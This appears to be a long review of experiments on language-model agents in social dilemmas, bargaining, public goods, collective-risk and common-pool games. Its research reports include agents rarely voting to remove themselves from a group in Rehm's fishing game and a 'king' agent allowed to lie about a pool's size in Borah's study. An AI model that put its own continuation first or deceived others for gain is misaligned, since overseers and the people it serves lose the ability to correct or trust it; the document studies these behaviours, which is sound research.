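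Okada and colleagues report that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their rewards. Consistent with this, the cautious agent in a pair compromised more than the bold one, whereas among people the bolder partner compromised more. When playing alone, agents with cautious personas had earned 7.7 points per trial, compared with 14.7 for those with bold personas, so a cautious agent could usually gain by moving towards its partner. All of these agents ran on one model, and their personas may have made them less flexible than people.

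### Bargaining over the division

When agents negotiate, neither can impose a division, and each may know things the other needs to find a good one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents bought materials such as wood, stone and gold from a shared supply. Each agent had three private projects that turned particular mixes of materials into points. Each could send up to five messages, and then both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both got zero.

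Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, under instructions to maximize their own rewards. When it had all the information, each model could find the best joint allocation on its own in one attempt.

In 12.5% of rounds, both agents ordered the same quantity of a shared material, which Yao, Zou and Hawkins call an equal split. Of these rounds, 48.8% had a suboptimal result. They interpret the pattern as "perfunctory fairness", a safe default that spares the agents from working out what each one needs.

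Dividing materials equally can give agents unequal rewards, as one of the study's scenarios shows. Two agents share 10 units of wood and 10 of stone. One agent's best project yields 2 points for each unit of stone, and the other's yields 4 points for every 2 units of wood. If each takes 5 units of both materials, they earn 10 and 8 points. If one takes all the stone and the other all the wood, they earn 20 each. The equal split therefore loses 22 of a possible 40 points, while the better plan gives both agents the same reward and requires neither to accept a loss.

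In a scenario with conflicting goals, splitting the wood and stone evenly earns each agent 9 points. The best total is 19, which the agents can reach if one gets 12 and the other gets 7. One agent would then have to give up 2 points so that the other could gain 3. An agent that insists on the even split may be protecting itself or upholding fairness, and the group loses only 1 point. The study's 48.8% figure combines cases like this with the wasteful ones.

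The figure is also less damning than it sounds, because rounds with an equal split were about as likely to fall short of the optimum as other rounds. Averaged over all pairings and levels of conflict, the study's results imply that about 48% of all rounds fell short. Suboptimal equal splits made up only 6.1% of all rounds, so they account for a small share of the suboptimal ones.

Taking turns at the higher reward would often have let the agents earn a large total and still receive equal rewards over time, much as it does in battle of the sexes, but they rarely did this. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the higher reward passed from one agent to the other in 16.3% of consecutive rounds, and the agents alternated across all four rounds in only 2.2% of games. Some of those games had compatible goals and so gave no reason to alternate, but the rate is still low for agents supposedly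 interested in fairness.

Results in commercial negotiation are similar. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate over goods, meals, rides and apartments. A contract covers a price and other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. The paper tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models.

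Agents nearly always reached a deal, and just 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time. But the deals captured only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain, depending on the model. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both close to the maximum and reasonably fair, even though a 72 to 28 split of the full gain would have counted as fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got close to the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but most of those were too unequal to qualify as fair.

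In these tasks, an agent that cared about equality had no reason to accept a smaller total. The price only moves money from buyer to seller, while the other terms determine how much there is to share. The agents could therefore have chosen the terms that created the most value, then set a price that compensated whoever was worse off under them. Equal splitting also can't explain most of the inefficient deals, because so many of them were unequal.

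### Fairness or a shortcut?

If agents split things equally because they value fairness, they should keep seeking equal outcomes after learning what their partner needs. If they do it to avoid exchanging information, they should mostly stop once they are given that information.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins ran this test with pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, putting both agents' project details in the prompt before the conversation began. Suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, and the pairs' average share of the best possible reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. The shortcut explanation predicts this drop in equal splits when agents can see the waste.

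The test doesn't rule out a concern for fairness, though. An agent that wanted equal *rewards* would also stop dividing the materials equally once it understood the projects, and the researchers measured only the quantities of materials. In the wood-and-stone scenario, a fair-minded agent and a selfish one would both switch to the plan that gives each agent 20 points. Only scenarios like the one with 12 and 7 points can distinguish the two, but the published comparison combines all levels of conflict.

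Another result is some evidence against the idea that agents choose equal splits to shorten the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its full allowance of messages more often than the other models, yet it produced the most equal splits, in 15.9% of rounds. GPT-5 Mini often stopped talking early and produced the fewest, at 10.7%. If agents chose equal splits only to finish sooner, we would expect the opposite pattern. Agents could still be using equal splits to avoid reasoning, since long conversations may contain little useful information.

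Free information also didn't help the pairs find the best plan more often. They found it in 52.9% of rounds without free information and 50.0% with it. Among rounds in which the agents could have done better, the share in which they repeated their previous allocation doubled, from 23.1% to 46.7%. Once free information removed one shortcut, the agents seem to have adopted another, which was to stick to an early plan.

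The bidding and Cournot experiments offer some support for both explanations. Yao, Chen and Zhang found that fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning, but also that an agent that didn't know its partner's valuation assumed it was the same as its own. An agent that assumes this will see equal play as the best plan for the group, whatever it thinks about fairness. Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when agents could see only the sum of everyone's actions. The researchers take this as a sign that fairness is built into the agents, but it may have happened simply because an agent that sees only a sum can't tell which partner to reward or punish.

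The clearest sign of a real preference for equality comes from Hosseini and Khanna, who gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet menus of possible divisions. The models did not have to work out an equal division themselves, and they chose it most of the time even when other options were more efficient. But they were dividing among other people and answering a question about fairness. In the bargaining games, the agents were told to maximize their own rewards. There, the use of an equal split as a shortcut explains more of the wasteful equal splits than a preference for equality does, though the direct test covers only one pair of models.

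## How do individual payoff and group welfare compare in large groups of agents?

Two agents that bargain can at least tell which of them is conceding. In a group of hundreds, a single agent's contribution barely changes the total, and whether giving seems to benefit an agent depends on which agents it is compared with. A giver seems to do worse than the takers in its own group, but it may seem to do better than takers in other groups.

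### Within a group and between groups

Willis and colleagues use a small public goods game as an example in their prompts. Each of six players has 1 point and either keeps it or gives it to a pool. The pool doubles, and all six share it equally, so every gift returns a third of a point to each player, including the giver. Giving therefore leaves the giver two-thirds of a point worse off but raises the group's total by 1 point.

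| Givers in the group | Each giver gets | Each keeper gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | – | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 6 |

In the mixed group, keepers earn twice as much as givers, but a group of six givers earns 12 points in total, compared with 6 for a group of six keepers.

If the three rows are treated as one population of 18 agents, nine givers and nine keepers, the givers average 1.67 points and the keepers 1.33. If the same agents regroup so that every group has three givers, each giver gets 1 point and each keeper gets 2. The population's total is 27 points either way, but which type averages more points depends on how the agents are grouped.

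The givers have a higher average in the first arrangement because they receive more gifts from others. Each gift is still a sacrifice, since a giver in any of these groups would gain two thirds of a point by keeping its point.

When agents copy whoever earns more, the outcome depends on whom they compare themselves with. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, copying within a single group favoured the smallest contributor, while copying in a larger, randomly mixed population favoured players who contributed exactly their fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

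### Copying the better-paid agents

Willis and colleagues studied copying on a larger scale. For each game, they collected 512 strategies with a Collective attitude and 512 with a Selfish one from each of their three models. Groups of 4 to 256 strategies then played 20 rounds of a game. The public goods game used the rules above, and the collective-risk game again required half the group to contribute.

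The third game has a common stock that regrows, like a forest. A restrained agent harvests half of its equal share of the stock and an intensive agent harvests all of it, so the intensive agent earns twice as much in any round. The stock recovers fully if everyone is restrained, but if everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left for the remaining 19 rounds.

The researchers first mixed each model's own Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the Collective share was around 40%, and all-Selfish groups of GPT-5.4 Mini came close to the worst possible total. Welfare stayed high for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite even when every strategy was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies were more likely to start by cooperating. With the common stock, however, Gemini's all-Collective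 groups of 64 got only halfway from the worst total to the best, while the other two models' Collective strategies did well at every group size.

The next stage simulated a population of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who could copy one another. In each generation, every user's agent played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and sometimes adopted that user's model and attitude. The pressure to copy success was mild, because the chance of copying was 50% when the two payoffs were equal and could not exceed 73%. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from 0 (worst possible total) to 1 (best).

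| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 0.65 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 0.57 | 9% | 0.23 |
| Common stock | 56% | 0.91 | 19% | 0.15 |

A welfare of 0.04 in the public goods game means agents averaged about 1.04 points a round. They would have averaged 1 point if nobody had contributed and 2 if everybody had.

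Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protected the small groups. If half the population is Collective, a random group of four is all Collective one time in 16, while a random group of 64 almost never is. The high payoffs in an all-Collective group make its members more likely to be copied.

A simpler explanation, at least for the public goods game, is that agents lose more by giving in a large group. A gift returns half a point to the giver in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a point in a group of 64, so the net loss nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97. In a group of four, one agent's choice is also a third of what each partner sees, and many strategies give only if enough others gave in the previous round. When the researchers had each agent play 16 games per generation, which evens out lucky groupings, the Collective shares barely changed. If lucky groupings had been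 sustaining cooperation, those shares should have dropped.

These results show what happens to givers. The researchers assigned the agents' attitudes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would give without being told to.

### A city of 225 agents

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao left that choice to the models. They adapted a model of residential segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. In their version, 225 copies of one language model live in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. At every step an agent stays where it is or moves to another block. Its payoff depends only on ρ, the share of places in its block that have a resident:

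- 2ρ if the block is at most half full
- 1.5 − ρ if it is more than half full

An agent's payoff peaks at 1 in a block with 25 residents and falls twice as fast below that number as above it. An agent in a block of 24 gets 0.96 and can get 0.98 by joining a block of 25. That move gains the agent 0.02 but lowers the city's total payoff by 1.40, because its 23 former neighbours lose 0.04 each and its 25 new neighbours lose 0.02 each.

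The city's total payoff is highest, at 225, when every block has 25 residents and each resident gets 1. This optimum is also a Nash equilibrium, because no resident can gain by moving. Li, Jia and Zhao call the city a social dilemma, but an agent may have to accept a loss only before the city reaches this optimum.

They classed every move with their nine-cell grid:

| | Total rises | Total unchanged | Total falls |
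|---|---|---|---|
| **Mover gains** | Win-win | Neutral self-gain | Selfish gain |
| **Mover unaffected** | Costless altruism | Futile move | Inadvertent sabotage |
| **Mover loses** | **Altruistic sacrifice** | Pointless self-harm | Lose-lose |

The grid doesn't capture the sacrifice an agent can make by staying where it is. An agent that could gain 0.02 by leaving a block of 24, but stays for the sake of others, gives up that gain even though it hasn't moved and its payoff hasn't changed.

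Efficiency is the final total divided by 225, and inequality is the Gini coefficient of the nine blocks' populations. In half the experiments, the agents also had a public message board where they could post anonymously and like one another's posts. After each step, the software deleted the less popular half of the posts.

| Model | Efficiency, no board | Efficiency, board | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, board |
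|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 53.8% | 63.6% |

Li, Jia and Zhao call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists" and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". The two groups differ clearly in efficiency, and the difference held under all three versions of the prompt.

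In the o3-mini results, self-interest leaves all residents with less than they could have had, but their payoffs are nearly equal. With the board, the city's efficiency of 0.8571 and Gini coefficient of 0.2252 are exactly what a city would have with two empty blocks and 32 or 33 residents in each of the other seven. Residents of that city all get 0.84 or 0.86, even though the blocks are unevenly filled.

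By that stage, one resident can't repair the damage by moving. A resident who moved to an empty block would get 0.04, and the total would fall by about 0.2 even after counting the relief to its former neighbours, so even an agent that cared only about the total would stay put. The successful models evened out the blocks early, when a useful move still required only a small personal loss.

The label "adaptive" fits only some of the egoists. The board hardly changed o3-mini's result, but it helped o1-mini, whose most frequent message urged everybody to stay in their current neighbourhoods. This call for restraint may explain why efficiency rose so much while altruistic moves remained rare. Social pressure was not the only thing that could change o1-mini's behaviour, though. The model also reached 0.936 without the board when the prompt advised agents to plan for the long term and consider how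 their moves would affect other people's decisions.

### Sacrifice, or a choice of goal?

The agents' logs contain two nearly opposite decisions. One o1-mini agent moved to raise its own payoff from 0.96 to 0.98 after calculating that the group's total would fall from 210.40 to 208.96. A DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a cut in its own payoff from 0.98 to 0.96 because its move would raise the total from 213.36 to 214.76.

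The DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a loss when it moved. One step later, the city had reached the optimum and the agent's payoff was 1.00, higher than before the move. A selfish agent that foresaw this would have made the same move.

The number of sacrifices is also unclear, because the column of altruistic moves combines sacrifice with costless altruism, and costless moves were available. For instance, an agent that leaves a block of 27 for a block of 23 gets 0.96 before and after, while the group's total rises. The numbers of moves also seem to have been small. Gemini's percentages without the board match seven altruistic moves and five win-win moves out of 13, in a city of 225 agents. DeepSeek-R1 was not consistently selfless. Without the board, 22.2% of its moves were selfish gains or inadvertent sabotage, compared with 14.5% for o1-mini.

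The prompt matters even more for interpreting the result. Every version gave the agent a formula for its personal reward and defined a collective reward as the sum of all residents' rewards, but none told the agent to maximize either one. In the main version, the agent had to explain its decision "considering both your personal reward and the system's collective reward". An agent prompted this way can adopt the collective reward as its goal.

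An agent that did so would produce a perfect city without having any self-interest to overcome. The physicists Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues had already solved a similar model with much simpler agents in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (2009), where a single parameter sets how much weight agents put on the collective benefit. When agents consider only that benefit, every block ends up half full, as *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) explains. Gemini and the DeepSeek models built the same city. A perfect total may not require every agent to put the group first. In *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (2018), "altruists" are agents that act on the change in the total, and even a tiny proportion of them greatly improves the outcome for everyone.

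Li, Jia and Zhao deny in their analysis that their successful agents behave like a simple calculator maximizing a global function, but in their conclusion they call the agents "Utilitarian Optimizers" that treat the city as a global maximization problem. The second description fits the evidence better. They could have tested the first description with a prompt that mentioned only the personal reward, but they didn't run one.

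The experiment does show that the two models have different defaults. Given the same two scores and the same instructions, o3-mini mostly pursued its own score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro pursued the city's.

### Giving up a place in the group

A loss of 0.02 that turns into a gain one step later is easy to accept. Gregory Rehm of Meta studied a far harder sacrifice in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. His groups had only five agents, but an agent could permanently give up its place in the group.

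The five agents fish in the same lake for 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, from its catch or its savings, or it starves and is out of the game. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 56, the group can take 28 fish a round indefinitely, which feeds exactly four agents. Even if the group empties the lake in the last round, it can catch at most 364 fish over the 12 rounds, which is enough for four agents (336) but not five (420).

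A group that loses one member early can therefore outlast a group that keeps all five. The agent that leaves gets none of the benefit, so this optimum is extremely unequal.

Agents could write laws as short computer programs that limited catches, moved savings between members or removed members. Software tried out each law and reported its immediate effects, and the group then decided by majority vote. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, with five runs per model in each condition. He counted a run as a success if the group reached the last round and nobody starved. Members removed by law didn't count as starved, so a group with one remaining member could succeed.

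| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, with no slack | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the smallest lake, one run in 40 succeeded.

The agents in the smallest lake recognized the remedy, which was to remove some of them. They proposed 118 laws that a trial run showed would remove someone immediately, but passed only two. Agents facing removal voted for such laws 6% of the time. Those who would have stayed voted for them only 18% of the time, so self-preservation can't fully explain the result. Agents also seem to have been reluctant to expel others.

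In the one successful run, the remedy was a law that removed four of the five members. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the law and was among those removed. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four agents it removed voted for it.

Models were much less likely to support a removal law they had written when it removed them. Nearly all removal laws used a general rule, such as removing the newest members, and the trial run then showed whom the rule would remove. In the smallest lake, a model not using extended reasoning supported its own law 66% of the time if the law removed others and 19% if it removed the model itself.

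Rehm also studied the vote outside the game, using a fixed law that removed one named agent. Agents approved their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when there were just enough, and 34% when the lake could not feed all five and removing one would save the others.

The extremes of 91% and 2.5% mentioned earlier come from the same vote in the smallest lake. Rehm got 91% by adding a note that praised sacrifice and promised it would be "rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". He treats the result as an upper bound because the note also endorsed removal outright. When fish were plentiful, the same note made almost no difference.

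#### Agreeing to a rule before knowing whom it hits

The form of a law could matter more than its content. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when its removal clause would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the trial run showed that someone would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when removal would happen only in a future crisis. Two thirds of the voters on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their stated reasons, so most had not overlooked the clause.

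A follow-up separated the effect of delaying the law from the effect of naming the agent it would remove. When the deferred law would remove the voter, 54% approved if the ballot didn't say so, and 15% approved if it named the voter. When a law would remove another agent, naming that agent lowered approval only from 56% to 51%. The agents were fairly willing to accept a law that might remove someone, but much less willing once they knew it would remove them.

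However, groups were less likely to remove anyone after passing a removal law that named nobody at the time of the vote. Across all of Rehm's experiments, 24 of these 66 laws were followed by a removal in the same run, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named somebody. Groups that acted early also did better. In the smallest lake, all seven runs that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. There were few runs, though, and the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

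In the smallest lake, letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the success rate to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40, and so did starting the group with a shared treasury of 100 units. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. Counting every run, 33 of the 200 agents survived to the end with extended reasoning and 56 with the treasury, compared with 18 when the group had neither.

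## When does an agent's sacrifice fail to help the group?

Agents can give up a great deal without making the group better off. In the volunteer's dilemma, a second volunteer gives up as much as the first but adds nothing to the group's benefit. This kind of waste can be large in the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a combined 120 units. If they fall short, then with probability *p* they lose whatever they have left.

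### Protection that costs more than the risk

Suppose *p* is 0.3. If nobody pays, each player has a 70% chance of keeping 40 units, for an expected payoff of 28. If all six pay the fair share of 20, they reach the target and each keeps 20 for certain. Each player has spent 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 12.

| Who pays at *p* = 0.3 | Each payer expects | Each non-payer expects | Group total |
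|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 28 | 168 |
| Five players pay 20 each | 14 | 28 | 98 |
| All six pay 20 each | 20 | – | 120 |

The mistake is hard for the players to notice. Once five players are paying, the sixth loses 8 units by joining them but raises their combined payoff by 30, so the group's total rises from 98 to 120. The total would have been 168 if nobody had paid.

Protection breaks even at *p* = 0.5, where both plans are worth 20 per player. Below 0.5, the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which is also the best outcome for the group. Above 0.5, nobody paying is still an equilibrium, because one player can't reach the target alone, but it is the worst equilibrium for the group.

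Huynh and colleagues ran ten games per model at each of eleven risk levels (*p*). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each earned less than the worst Nash equilibrium in all 50 of its games with *p* below 0.5, and in none of its 40 games with *p* above 0.5 and below 1. They behaved almost identically in both ranges, paying about 21 and 20 units per player.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because when *p* is below 0.5 the worst equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, and a group that pays anything falls short of it. The size of the loss is more informative. At *p* = 0.3, Gemini's groups lost 29% of what they could have expected and Claude's lost 32%.

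Some of that loss may reflect caution. A player that values a payoff at its square root would slightly prefer a certain 20 (4.47) to a 70% chance of 40 (4.43). But caution can't explain why four of the five models also contributed at zero risk. Not knowing the better plan doesn't explain much of the loss either, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified in separate calls which plan paid more at a given risk, but still contributed the same amount.

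### Missing by one payment, and overshooting

The other models lost payoff in different ways. The table covers games among copies of one model. The best possible payoff averages 25.5 per player across the eleven risk levels.

| Model | Games reaching the target | Average payoff | Share of best payoff lost | Games below the worst equilibrium when 0.5 < *p* < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 21% | 0% |
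| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 25% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 57% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% | 93% |

Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, but in the tenth, 95% of its copies paid nothing. The pool most often held 108 units before that last round, one round of payments short of the target. At *p* = 0.9, a copy that has paid 18 units and misses the target ends with 2.2 units on average. That is less than the 4 it would have averaged if nobody had ever paid, and less than the 20 it would have kept if everyone had paid 2 more. Across all the games with the standard prompt, Qwen skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number.

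Copies of Grok 4.20 always reached the target, on average in about the seventh round, but each then paid another 13 units into the pool. At *p* = 0.9, the copies paid 38.2 units on average and kept 1.8, which is less than their expected payoff if nobody had paid.

Grok and Gemini would rank equally by success rate, although Gemini's copies kept four times as much. Success rate would also hide a drop in Qwen's payoff. When the researchers removed two prompt phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but its average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because its copies now contributed far too much.

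GPT-5.6 Luna's failures look more like the coordination problem of the volunteer's dilemma. In the last round, it skipped its payment 2% of the time when the group needed that payment to reach the target, and 53% of the time when fair shares from the other five would have been enough. If all six copies reason this way, each can leave the payment to the others. Of Luna's groups that were exactly on schedule after nine rounds, 92% reached the target, compared with only 27% of those that were ahead of schedule, though there were just 26 such games.

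### Payments that can't change the outcome

Huynh and colleagues also grouped one copy of a model with five simple programs. In some games the programs never contributed, so the group could not reach the target. In others they contributed 4 units every round and met the target without the model's help. In both cases, contributing left the model worse off and did not benefit its partners.

A model that doesn't know how its partners will behave may reasonably pay at first. But by about the sixth round, it could tell from the record that further payments would make no difference. Three of the models then nearly stopped, paying at most 1.1 more units per game on average. Qwen paid another 12.1 units with partners who never paid and 8.1 with partners who always paid 4. Grok paid another 11.1 and 16.2 units, respectively. These payments aren't sacrifices in the sense used here, because they raised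 nobody's payoff.

The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of them. But models could work out the total from the history, and Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly did.

In the remaining games, the programs either paid the fair share every round or copied the group's average, which had the same effect. The model then did best by paying nothing when *p* was below 0.5 and exactly 20 when *p* was higher. Across all 1,000 games with programs, the models played perfectly in 186, and in each of these the best choice happened to be the fair share.

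### The same habit in different company

Whether an agent's overpayment helps depends on who else is in the group. The table shows expected payoffs at *p* = 0.9 when one copy of a model joins five copies of another. Each mixed group played only ten games.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other five | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Gemini | – | 20.0 | 120 |
| One Qwen, five Gemini | 9.5 | 9.2 | 55 |
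| Six Qwen | – | 2.2 | 13 |
| One Grok, five Qwen | 8.8 | 13.5 | 76 |
| Six Grok | – | 2.6 | 16 |
| One Luna, five Grok | 30.6 | 5.8 | 60 |

Gemini paid exactly its fair share, which worked perfectly among its own copies but left no room for error. When a single Qwen agent skipped its last payment, the group's total fell by more than half, and that agent lost almost as much as the others did.

Grok's extra payments were useless in a group of Groks, but in a group of Qwens they often covered the missing last-round payments, and the group's total rose about sixfold. Grok did better there than among its own copies, though the five Qwens gained most. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever pays least ends up with the most. Luna benefited from this when it joined five Groks, where it paid an average of only 10.5 units across three risk levels, about half its usual amount.

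### When a selfish instruction helps everyone

If agents misjudge what helps the group, telling them to cooperate may not improve the result. Researchers saw a sign of this in a 2024 experiment with Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing groups of artificial agents, where the language-model agents told to be cooperative earned the least.

In newer work, Willis and colleagues found that cooperative instructions usually raised group welfare in their games, but Huynh and colleagues found cases where a selfish instruction left the group better off. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its payments from 20.9 units to 0.3 when told that only its own cash mattered, so each copy kept 39.7 units instead of 19.1. Gemini's copies each kept 38.6 units instead of 20.

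The selfish instruction also moved GPT-5.6 Luna closer to the group's best plan when there was some risk. With that instruction, it paid an average of 7.7 units at *p* = 0.1 and 20.1 at *p* = 0.9, whereas with the standard prompt it paid about 20 at both. The other models showed no comparable change. The experiment didn't include an instruction to maximize the group's payoff, so any clear goal might have had the same effect.

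### Who collects what restrained agents leave?

All six players in the collective-risk game have the same powers. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the rest, adapting an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money out, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

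An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, and each of the four agents earns a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that leaves $3 gives up 1 point and gets back 0.75, for a loss of a quarter of a point. Each of the other three gains 0.75, so the group as a whole gains 2 points, before counting the pool's regrowth. If another agent then takes the $3, that agent gets 1 point and the first gets nothing, so the group gains nothing from the first agent's restraint.

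Borah compared four versions. In the first, all agents are equal, choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. In the third, a king also chooses last and may take everything that's left. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows the group's total payoff, averaged over five runs.

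| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,052 | 1,083 | 953 | 640 |
| GPT-5 | 925 | 942 | 185 | 178 |
| o3 | 929 | 704 | 551 | 587 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 920 | 512 | 62 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 611 | 312 | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,032 | 195 | 42 | 46 |

For these six models, all from 2024 and 2025, a king cut the total payoff by 68% on average. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 77%. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, agents in groups of equals took more than a sustainable equal share in 8.9% of their decisions, while powerful agents did so in up to 100% of theirs.

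The averages for Llama-3.3-70B under a king fit only one course of play, the same in all five runs. In the first round, the three subordinates took $45 between them, an average of $15, which is the most each agent can take if the pool is to refill completely. The king then took $60 of the remaining $75. The pool grew back to only $30, the subordinates took $27 of it, and it collapsed.

The king finished with 24.5 points and the subordinates with 12.5 each on average. The king had collected most of what the subordinates left, but still did far worse than members of a group of equals, who averaged 230 points. The subordinates were more restrained than the king in the first round, but in the second they took more than twice the sustainable amount and the king took nothing.

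Groups with a powerful agent didn't always collapse. GPT-4o's groups survived every run under a boss or an honest king. In the surviving run that Borah illustrates, the king took little until the final round, when the pool no longer had to last. Across the eleven models, the larger the share the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86). Part of that relation is arithmetic, since whatever a king takes comes out of the pool.

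### Do cooperative models make better teammates?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether games like these predict how well agents work together on real tasks, using 41 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, and copies of it then worked in four teams to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. One team prepared the data, one built a model, one evaluated it and one wrote the text. All four teams shared one budget, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was complete.

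The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects on made-up datasets, so they knew the correct findings. GPT-5.4 mini graded every report for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's behaviour in a game.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
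| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| Taking from a common pool when members can punish one another | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Giving to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Paying towards a collective-risk target | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Spending on joint production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

These figures control for the model's size, whether it was a reasoning variant, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. They also control for the task, budget and team size. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts its success in teamwork and is distinct from its general ability.

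The results support the claim that behaviour in games tells us something about team performance, but not the stronger claim that more cooperative models do better. In the public goods game, where giving is clearly a sacrifice, more generous models wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete, but of higher quality. Models that took less from the common pool wrote more accurate reports of lower quality.

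Spending on joint production was the only behaviour related to all three scores in the same direction, but it isn't a simple measure of selfishness. In that game, each agent draws units from a shared pool at its own expense to improve its part of a joint product, and one poor part can ruin the whole product. A selfish agent draws nothing, while the group does best when every agent draws 6 units. Drawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that, but the analysis fits a single straight line across both ranges.

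High numbers can be misleading in the other games too. Some of the smallest models, such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about 1 was enough. In another game, they took close to the maximum from the common pool. They probably favoured large numbers in both games, rather than being generous in one and greedy in the other.

The two common-pool rows are also best read together, because their effects on quality are huge and opposite, which often happens when two measures are closely correlated. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain only 0.13 in quality.

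Game behaviour was only modestly related to accuracy, since no behaviour shifted the score by more than 0.065. The game behaviours and all the controls together explained about 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. When the researchers estimated game behaviour separately from the reports, the share explained for quality dropped to about 40%, but most of the individual relations kept their direction and strength.

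The number of projects also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model has one set of game scores, so the analysis has only 41 profiles to compare, and it includes eleven characteristics of each model. The equation has no term for other differences between models and treats repeated results from one model as independent, which probably makes the estimates look too precise. Kumar and colleagues call the relation a predictive association and make no causal claim.

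The study came closer to testing cause and effect when it prompted agents to consider what others were thinking. In the games, this brought their play nearer to the group optimum. In the scientific projects, a similar prompt slightly raised completeness, by 0.023, but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. All the agents in the projects had the same goal, so the projects tested teamwork without requiring any agent to accept less than its peers.

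## Do models that reason more give up less?

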